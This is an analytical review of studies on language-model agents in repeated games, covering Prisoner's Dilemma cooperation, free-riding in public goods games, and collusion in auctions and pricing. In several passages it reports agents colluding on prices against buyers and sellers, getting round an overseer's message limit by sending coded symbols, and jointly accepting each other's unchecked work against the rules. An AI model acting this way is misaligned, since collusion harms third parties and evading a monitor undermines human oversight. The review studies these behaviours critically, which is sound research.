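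Play against the constant cooperator gives more direct evidence about exploitation. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated with that opponent 100% of the time and far less with a constant defector. They therefore did not exploit a partner that never retaliates, and they limited their losses to one that always defects. However, because they never defected against the cooperator, they may not have discovered that it would not retaliate.

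### Forgiveness and its opposite

Affonso sorts the models by how they respond to the opponent's previous move. He calls most Claude models "strict reciprocators" and the three Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", because the Gemini models cooperated after less than 3% of defections, compared with 4 to 9% for Claude. He likens the Gemini pattern to grim trigger.

These figures don't support much of a distinction. A forgiveness rate of 4.5% means cooperating after about one defection in 22, which rarely matters in a ten-round match. Pure tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a forgiveness rate of zero. A grim-trigger player would differ by continuing to defect against opponents that had returned to cooperation, which would lower how often it cooperates after its opponent does. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on that measure is lower than Opus 4.6's (77.5% against 92.8%), but much of the gap comes from the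 last round, where Gemini 3 Pro always defects. Without that round, its rate would be roughly 87%.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, cooperated in 22.2% of rounds after its opponent had defected, but in only 14.3% after its opponent had cooperated. Affonso points out that an opponent could exploit this by defecting. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it rests on more than 3,000 pairs of rounds. However, the figures combine ten different games. If Llama cooperated more in the games where its opponents defected more, the combined figures could show this pattern even if Llama never rewarded defection within any one game.

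Combining different opponents causes a similar problem when comparing frontier models with cheaper ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, cooperated in 39.8% of rounds, far less than Opus 4.6, and Affonso suggests that more capable models may cooperate more. But the two faced different opponents, which had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds for Opus 4.6 and only 50% for Haiku. Haiku's reply rates (68.5% cooperation after cooperation and 5.1% after defection) imply that it cooperates in about 37% of rounds after the first. With Opus 4.6's mix of opponents' moves, the same reply rates would give 51%, against 68% for Opus 4.6, closing nearly half the gap. The models partly caused the difference in opponents' moves, since a model that defects more provokes more retaliation, but the overall cooperation rate still depends on the opponents as well as the model.

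### Changes between model generations

Affonso found that cooperation rates changed a lot from one model version to the next, and not always in the same direction. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Larger models from the same companies don't follow these trends consistently. GPT-5.3 cooperated in 23.0% of rounds and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7%, cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

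In Affonso's figures, cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and defection rose from about 50% to 94%. That is a large change for a buyer who expects an upgraded agent to treat its trading partners as before. However, the figures don't support his warning that a company making this switch would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The factor of 33 compares GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate with that of GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller size class.

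The estimates for frontier models are also imprecise. With one trial per pairing, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's overall rate runs from 63.8% to 79.3%, so the small differences among the four frontier Claude models are not meaningful. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality in the prompt, but did not run these checks at scale. The newest models in his data are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since appeared, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which Foster tested on matching pennies. Earlier generations differed so much that the old rates may not apply to these newer models.

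### When the match can end at any time

Affonso's models knew when the match would end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) instead ended each match at random and told the models the chance that it would end after any given round. The discount factor is then the chance of another round, so it can be compared directly with the threshold of 0.5.

They ran seven tournaments, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies of each of ten scripted strategies and two language models. Every player played every other. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average scores tended to gain copies and weak ones tended to lose them, which imitates natural selection. In the prompt, they gave the model the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the previous moves, and told it to maximise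 its total score.

| Chance of ending after each round | Discount factor | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the first two conditions, threats can sustain cooperation, and both models mostly cooperated. In the third they can't, and Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before. The direction of Gemini's change fits the theory, but Payne and Alloui-Cros tested nothing between 0.75 and 0.25, so the results don't show whether it switches near 0.5.

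At a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. Gemini grew from two copies to 16, and the other eight places went to a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. Even so, the two language models' average scores were close, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when there were still many cooperators to earn points with, whereas Gemini's average includes later phases in which it mostly met other defectors.

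Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about how long the match would last and acted on that reasoning. Each model had to explain its move before making it, and two other language models classified a tenth of the explanations. In the 75% condition, Gemini referred to the length of the match in 146 of 148 explanations on which the classifiers agreed, and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. Ten explanations are too few to say much about GPT-4o mini. For Gemini, the change in play is better evidence than the explanations, because a model can mention the length of the match even if it did not affect the move.

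The players in the seventh tournament were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a program that infers its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These four rates are enough to distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, while Affonso's two reply rates are not. The table rows for tit-for-tat and grim trigger follow from their rules.

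| Player | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

Gemini played close to grim trigger. Claude 3 Haiku forgave most defections and still finished with five copies, up from four, while GPT-4o mini fell to three. Forgiveness did little harm against these opponents because the random player disappeared by the fourth phase, and the remaining players almost always cooperated once cooperation was under way.

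The same comparison shows that forgiveness depends heavily on the opponents. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5% of one-sided defections in the tournament with ten scripted strategies, but after 47.3% among the other language models. Overall cooperation rates also vary widely between studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated 28.5% and 50.3% of the time in Affonso's study, but 85.2% and 87.6% in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament. Affonso used different opponents and a known last round, and six of his games were not the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperation rate therefore means little without a description of the opponents and the ending rule. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models now several generations old.

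Testing against more opponents has not settled much. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 scripted strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models matched or beat the best of these strategies and were quick to cooperate, retaliate and forgive. But they don't name the models, they compare them with only ten people, and they contradict themselves about whether models or people adapt faster when an opponent changes strategy. They also report that the models cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and averaged 4.25 points, but with the payoffs they used, a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37. Unless the two figures cover different rounds, at least one is wrong.

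### One-shot defection and ways to restore cooperation

If players cooperate because they expect future rounds, they should stop when no rounds remain. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. They told each model to maximise its own points. In their game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and one-sided defection gives the defector 3 and the cooperator 0. These payoffs again put the threshold at 0.5.

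In a single round, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and every other model almost always defected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that defected, but in Affonso's study it cooperated in 32.2% of final rounds. A final round has the same incentives as a single-round game, but it comes after nine rounds with the same partner. Affonso's prompts, as he describes them, contained the rules, the history and a request for a move, so the instruction to maximise points in the single-round study could also account for some of the difference.

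Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that make cooperation possible for purely self-interested players. One rule repeats the game with the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. To reduce the effect of luck, they ran every match for 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance that the match would have lasted that long. Another rule changes the partner every round but shows the model how the new partner played before.

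Under a third rule, a player can delegate its decision to a mediator, a program whose plan everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. A player who refuses while the other delegates faces a defector and gets at most 1, so delegating is the better choice.

Contracts change the payoffs. For example, a contract could require each player to pay the other 2 points if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator ends up with 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector with 3 − 2 = 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Tewolde and colleagues had the models propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

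| Rule | Average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| New partners, with their past moves | 1.41 | not calculated |
| New partners, with their past moves and those of their earlier partners | 1.36 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Contract | 1.84 | 2.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common. Without any added rule, selection drives out the cooperators. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, models that fail to cooperate earn less, so selection drives them out instead. This suggests that cooperation can survive when competing users each choose the most profitable model, as long as the rules reward it.

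Repetition increased cooperation much less when partners changed. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in its last game than with one that had no record. An agent that reciprocates reliably with one partner may therefore be a poor partner to strangers, and a test with a fixed opponent wouldn't reveal this.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%, which made little difference to play with a fixed partner. All of these values are above the threshold, so self-interested players had no reason to play differently. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini's cooperation fell steeply only when the chance dropped below 50%.

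When the models explained their choices, they mostly referred to their own payoffs and the strategic situation. A model could therefore cooperate often under these rules without caring about its partner at all. For a safety test, a single-round game and a known last round are better evidence of what an agent does when cooperation does not benefit it.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

Some researchers suspect that training models to reason at length makes them more selfish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. In its experiment, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, which is similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma but for larger groups. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token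 an agent contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that agent, but if everyone contributes all 20, everyone gets 32.

In each round, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Spending one token on a reward gave the recipient one token, while spending one on a punishment took three from the recipient. The prompts gave the agents no goal.

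Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people in the original experiment (18.3). GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed less. The o1-mini model averaged 5.4 tokens and contributed five or fewer in 69% of its decisions, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count as free-riding. The four models without special training in reasoning never contributed that little.

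The experiment doesn't establish the title's suggestion that reasoning itself was responsible. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of the company's training. The o3-mini model contributed more at higher levels of reasoning effort, with 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It never fell into the free-riding range at medium effort, but it did so in 30% of decisions at high effort. The experimenters could afford only one run at high effort and one of o1-preview.

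Affonso compared three models with versions or relatives that reason before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of rounds without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cooperated in 36.6% of rounds, more than the 31.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Cooperation was not much lower with reasoning in any of these pairs. In single-round games, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected with or without reasoning. They speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models, which would make the two kinds of model behave more alike.

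Some early reasoning models did free-ride in this game, but the studies together don't show that reasoning generally makes a model less cooperative. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are also evidence against cooperation being a fixed trait. It was the most generous model in the public goods game, yet it cooperated in only 19.9% of rounds in Affonso's study.

### What two moves cannot show

Players in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma can't send each other messages, so an agent can't promise to cooperate and then break its word, or misstate its intentions to its opponent. Explanations that a model writes for the experimenter don't change this, since the opponent never sees them. We can't tell from the moves alone whether Gemini 3 Pro planned its last-round defection from the start or considered each round separately and noticed only in round 10 that no retaliation could follow.

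Mutual cooperation also always gives both players the same payoff, so they can't cooperate while arguing over who gets the larger share. One player can get more than the other by defecting occasionally, but this lowers their combined payoff. The game therefore can't distinguish an agent that asks for half of a joint gain from one that holds out for nine-tenths.

Above all, the game has no outsider whom cooperation could harm. The payoffs, the threshold of 0.5 and the strategies can stay the same if the two players are rival sellers. An agent that starts with a high price, keeps it high while its rival does the same and answers every price cut with its own is playing tit-for-tat, but it is also helping to sustain a cartel that harms buyers.

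Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion at the expense of others, and one of their four games shows how easily this can happen. They describe the Traveler's Dilemma as a game in which two sellers each set a price between 2 and 5 dollars, and the cheaper seller gains market share. They count it as full cooperation when both sellers charge 5. Repetition raised the sellers' average payoff from 2.19 to 3.08, and contracts raised it to 4.13, which is a success by their measure. The customers who would pay those prices are not players, so the score doesn't include them.

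## Repeated auctions: how bidding agents come to collude

Unlike the Traveler's Dilemma, an auction includes the party that loses from collusion, the seller. Whatever the bidders save by bidding low, the seller loses in income, so anyone with a record of the bids can calculate the loss. Bidders can keep their bids low without exchanging messages, as a very small auction can illustrate.

### Why low bids can hold

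In the auction that Arumugam and colleagues use, values of 2 and 4 are equally likely and the possible bids are 1, 2 and 3. Suppose one bidder bids 1 when the item is worth 2 to it and 2 when the item is worth 4. The other bidder then faces bids of 1 and 2 with equal probability. Its average earnings from each possible bid are as follows.

| Value of the item | Bid 1 | Bid 2 | Bid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
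| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |

At a value of 4, for example, a bid of 2 beats a bid of 1 and ties with a bid of 2, so it wins three times in four. Each win earns 2, which makes the average 1.5. The best bids are 1 at a value of 2 and 2 at a value of 4. The first bidder already follows this rule, so two bidders who follow it are in equilibrium. Each earns (0.25 + 1.5)/2 = 0.875 a round on average. The seller gets 1 when both values are low, which happens in a quarter of rounds, and 2 otherwise, or 1.75 on average.

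If both bidders always bid 1 instead, each earns 1 a round and the seller gets 1. In a single round, this arrangement would not last. A bidder with a value of 4 earns 1.5 on average by keeping to the low bid, because it wins only half the ties. By bidding 2 it wins for certain and earns 2, so cheating gains it 0.5. (At a value of 2 there is no temptation, since a bid of 2 leaves no profit.) But if the bidders respond by going back to competitive bidding for good, the cheat loses 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 in every later round. Low bids therefore hold when

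$$0.5 \le 0.125 \cdot \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge 0.8.$$

The gain from cheating is four times the cost per round, so the bidders must expect at least four more rounds on average. This is the same calculation that gave 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the bidders cooperate at the seller's expense.

The 0.8 figure also depends on what the bidders expect to happen after someone cheats. The single round has other equilibria, some much worse for the bidders.

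| How both bidders bid | Each bidder earns | Seller gets | Discount factor needed if this follows cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at value 2, 2 at value 4 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.8 |
| Always 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 at value 2, 3 at value 4 | 0.375 | 2.75 | 0.44 |

In the last two rows, a bidder who values the item at 2 bids its full value, so it can't make a profit. It has no reason to change its bid, because a bid of 1 would never win. These equilibria are a little artificial, but they are harsher threats, so less patient bidders could use them to keep bids low.

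They also matter because the actual test lasts only six rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in every earlier round. It need not do so here, because the last round has both a good and a bad equilibrium for the bidders. Suppose both bid 1 for five rounds and use the first row of the table in the sixth, but switch to the last row as soon as either bids more than 1. Cheating in round five gains 0.5 and costs 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5 in round six, so the cheater gains nothing overall. Cheating earlier costs more. Two self-interested bidders could therefore bid low for most of a six-round auction, even if both know when it ends.

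All these threats work only if the bidders can notice cheating. If they learn only whether they won, a bidder who loses with a bid of 1 can't tell whether its rival bid 2 or won a tie at 1.

### Does the auction have an equilibrium?

Arumugam and colleagues list the auction as a game without a Nash equilibrium. They use this to explain why every model they tested in it had a negative safety score, and call it "a structural limit of the domain". Specifically, they claim that no equilibrium exists against AggressiveBid, their scripted opponent that always bids 3, because the best response requires overbidding.

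The game does have equilibria, including the three above. An equilibrium is a property of all the players' strategies together, so it makes little sense to look for one against a fixed opponent. The agent needs a best reply instead. When the item is worth 4, it should bid 3, which ties and earns 0.5 on average, while any lower bid loses. When the item is worth 2, it should bid 1 and let the opponent win. With this strategy, the agent earns an average of 0.25 a round and never pays more than the item is worth.

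The aggressive bidder does worse, since it earns nothing on average. Always bidding 3 can't be part of any equilibrium, because a bidder with a value of 2 would do better to bid 1. Arumugam and colleagues may have meant this, but an agent can still play well against such an opponent.

The aggressive bidder does not explain the negative scores either. The Gemma model with the best score after SEPO training had a payoff of 0.750, an exploitability of 0.021 and an externality cost of 0.208. With the published weights, exploitability takes only 0.025 points off the payoff and the externality cost takes off 0.37, which leaves about +0.35, but the published score is −0.900. If the formula was applied as printed, the 1.25-point difference comes from the collusion term, which measures how the agent bids alongside a partner that always bids low.

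### Low bids without threats

Economists had found algorithms bidding low together before anyone tried language models. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that learn by Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Both value the item at 1 in every round and can bid anything from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For each possible bid $b$, a bidder keeps an estimate $Q(b)$ of how much that bid is worth in the long run. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

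$$Q(b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(b) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(b') \,\right].$$

Here $r$ is the profit from the round, $\alpha$ (0.05) is the weight on new experience and $\gamma$ (0.99) is the discount factor. The bidder keeps no record of what its rival did, so it can't carry out a strategy like grim trigger.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations, each with two bidding agents competing in a million auctions. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both agents to bid 0.95. The agents reached it in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the seller earned an average of 0.24, compared with the 0.95 it would have earned at equilibrium.

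The difference comes from what a winning bidder learns. Suppose both bidders in a first-price auction bid 0.3 until one tries 0.4 and wins every time. The loser then tries other bids, and in time both may settle on 0.4. They win as often as they did at 0.3 but pay more, so their estimates of the payoff from 0.4 fall until 0.3 looks better again and both drift back. A first-price winner also gains by lowering its bid until it barely beats its rival's, which brings bids down further. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no reason to bid lower. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started second-price bidders at low bids, the bids rose back to 0.95 as long as the bidders experimented enough.

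The seller loses three-quarters of its income, but neither bidder threatens or punishes the other. Low bids alone therefore can't show whether bidders are enforcing a collusive arrangement, and further tests are needed to find out.

The result also reversed the usual concern, since economists have more often discussed collusion in second-price auctions, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023). It is less clear how far the result applies to actual advertising markets. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that the result rests entirely on Q-learning, while the main bidding systems on large platforms solve the different problem of spreading a limited budget over many auctions.

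Banchio and Skrzypacz found that simulated bidders raised their bids to the competitive level, instead of colluding, when they were told the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019. With it, a Q-learning bidder can update its estimates for all possible bids after each round. Once its rival bids 0.4, it learns that 0.3 would have lost, so it stops trying to return to 0.3.

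### Language models in a first-price auction

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran nearly the same auction with two copies of GPT-4, which bid against each other for 300 rounds. In each run, the item had a fixed value of 1, 3.2 or 10 to both copies. After each round, each copy was told whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. Each prompt contained the history of up to 100 past rounds and the notes the copy had written for itself in the previous round. The instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the other bidder.

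Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt that differed in one clause. One reminded the model that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when it wins, and the other that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true of any first-price auction.

| Reminder in the prompt | Bids | Average profit per bidder, as a share of the item's value | Seller's income, as a share of the item's value |
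|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | Often well below the value | 11.5% | About 77% |
| Higher bids win more often | Close to the full value | 0.6% | About 99% |

The last column follows from the profits, since the bidders and the seller divide the full value of the item between them. In the single-round equilibrium, both bidders bid the full value and earn nothing, so any profit they make comes out of the seller's income. One ordinary piece of auction advice cost the seller more than a fifth of that income. A company could easily include such advice without intending to collude.

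The effect is smaller than with Q-learning, where the seller lost about three-quarters, but it took 300 rounds rather than a million. The language models also bid low despite knowing the lowest winning bid, the information that ended the low bidding in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations. Fish and colleagues didn't test a version without this information, so it may still have helped the seller. But a bidder that reasons about its rival could use it to notice when the rival breaks an arrangement to bid low, which would make the arrangement easier to enforce.

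The experiment does not establish that the models were restraining each other, because a model told that low bids raise profits may bid low for that reason alone. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in their pricing experiments but not in the auction. The auction results also come from only 24 runs in March 2024, with a model that is now several generations old.

### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues learned most of what they report about the models' reasons from a pricing game. Two sellers of similar products set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profits. GPT-4 sellers charged more than the competitive price under both prompts tested. When the prompt stressed long-run profit and didn't mention undercutting, their joint profit came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn.

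The experimenters tested whether the models' stated reasons affected their prices by going back to an early round, erasing a seller's notes and giving it a new plan. Including a sentence about avoiding price wars raised the seller's next price by about 5% of the monopolist's markup, and including one about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is better evidence than the notes alone, but the effect is modest. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, so avoiding one is probably only part of the explanation.

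Sellers also tended to lower their price in the round after a rival cut its own, and this response was stronger under the prompt that produced higher prices.

The pricing result has held up better than the auction result, because Fish and colleagues reproduced it with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Asking a model whether it would collude does not protect against collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

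### Sellers who can talk

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and the market matches the highest bids with the lowest offers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers trade units of metal for 30 rounds. A unit cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer. Each agent could trade one unit per round, at a price halfway between the matched bid and offer. Here the sellers might collude, which would hurt the buyers.

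The experimenters varied whether sellers could message each other, which models played the sellers, and what pressure the sellers were under. The number of sales in the table is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the sellers' profit by their average margin over $80.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate sales, out of 150 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
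| GPT-4.1, with messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| With messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| With messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| With messages, pressure and an overseer | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their offers grew more alike over time. A separate language model that read their reasoning also rated them as coordinating more. But they sold less and earned less in total. With ten sessions in each condition, the 95% confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that messages encourage sellers to try to coordinate than that they succeed.

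With five buyers and five sellers who each trade one lot, everyone wants to trade at any price between $80 and $100, so supply equals demand across the whole range and competition could produce any price within it. Agrawal and colleagues count prices above $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as higher than competition would produce, but an average of $90.52 is not in itself a sign of collusion. Comparisons between conditions are more informative.

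Pressure had the clearest effect. Some sellers received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they did not maintain healthy profit margins. Their prices rose to about $96, far above the range in the other conditions, and stayed there even when the sellers knew that an overseer was reading their messages. But the chief executive also told them that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades. A seller can raise that average on its own by refusing low offers, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain the high prices. Whether or not the sellers colluded, buyers were worse off, because they paid more and most possible trades never happened.

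Without the pressure, oversight did reduce prices. If the overseer, another language model, gave the sellers' messages its highest collusion score, the experimenters permanently limited messages to five characters. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate by sending single symbols, such as a downward arrow.

Mixing models made less difference. In separate sessions with both models among the buyers, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, and $89.37 with three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers. Claude sellers lowered their offers more readily to secure a sale, but the confidence intervals overlap here too. The mixed group earned the most, at $638, so using different models as sellers did not clearly protect the buyers.

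### What weakens collusion between sellers

Competing companies are unlikely to use identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between agents affect collusion, using a repeated pricing game rather than an auction. Most of their sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A match ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. They ran each condition ten times.

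| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price of $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One language model, one adaptive Q-learning program | $1.58 | 8% | Did not settle |
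| One large model, one smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | Did not settle |

Patience is the discount factor in the prompt, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. The results fit the theory that high prices last only if both sellers care enough about later rounds. Fish and colleagues found that telling sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones left prices almost unchanged, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. The two findings are compatible because a seller can prefer earlier profits and still care a great deal about later ones, while a seller with a discount factor of 0 doesn't care about later profits at all.

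Keppo and colleagues also work out how access to data should matter. If a rival notices cheating only with probability $\rho$, the threat of punishment shrinks in proportion. In the worked auction above, the condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.125\rho}.$$

If detection is certain, this is 0.8, as before, and if the chance of detection is 50%, it rises to about 0.89. In the experiment, prices were indeed much lower when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. This supports limiting how much pricing data competitors share.

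A difference in model size, by contrast, hardly lowered prices. When the 32-billion-parameter model played a 14-billion-parameter one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Prices took more than twice as long to settle as they did between two equal models, but ended up nearly as high. A regulator therefore can't count on a gap in capability to keep a market competitive.

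Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, which overstates how much additional sellers weakened collusion. Competition should lower prices further when there are more sellers. By their demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Four sellers therefore charged about 23% more than the competitive price, and five charged about 15% more. Three sellers charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three firms would charge. Adding a fourth and fifth seller did weaken collusion, but prices were still well above the competitive level.

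Prompts that tell agents to avoid collusion may help. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that sellers responded to such prompts. However, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites an experiment on markets where firms choose quantities, in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when it was enforced.

How a company connects the model to its market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a pricing game in which all customers buy from the cheaper seller, much as the lowest offer wins some auctions. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Prices moved toward the competitive level when both agents instead received summaries of their own past profits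 and chose probabilities for different prices only periodically. A test of the model and prompt alone could miss this difference.

### When the reward ends or a partner leaves

Once agents have begun to collude, an operator might try to stop them by removing the incentive or replacing one of them. Cahyono tested both remedies in a game about checking work rather than in a market. Two agents each examine a piece of code, then decide whether to accept the other's findings. The rules let them accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the log never fits into the 200-character messages they can send. They can therefore follow the rules only by rejecting, although accepting usually earns more points. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both accept.

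He saved 15 histories for each of three recent models at the point where the pair had colluded twice, then resumed each history under different conditions.

| What changed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each improper acceptance cost 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
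| Both agents lost their memory, and the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all, so the reward started the behaviour. Continuing it required memory but not further rewards.

When one agent was replaced and the reward was removed, the newcomer never accepted, so joint collusion ended, but the remaining agent still accepted improperly in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. With the reward still in place, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6 Luna and 13 of 15 for Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run, whether one agent was new or both were.

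Fixing the underlying problem worked best. Cahyono had deliberately made some of the work faulty, and once the agents could send complete logs, they rejected it in all but two of 135 cases across the three models.

These agents could not both follow the rule and approve good work, so accepting a summary was a fairly sensible response, as Cahyono says himself. Bidders in an auction face no such conflict, so we can't assume that their low bids would persist in the same way. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and a double auction, but even new agents did not reliably start out competing, so he had no baseline for telling persistent collusion from ordinary play. We still don't know whether a bidding ring would survive the replacement of one member.

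### The seller's side of the market

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, auctions can measure how much collusion harms a third party, the seller. The amount of harm depends on the auction's design. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Banchio and Skrzypacz, both bidders value the item equally, so low bids only move money from the seller to the bidders. In Arumugam and colleagues' version, some items go to the bidder who values them less, so part of the seller's loss benefits nobody.

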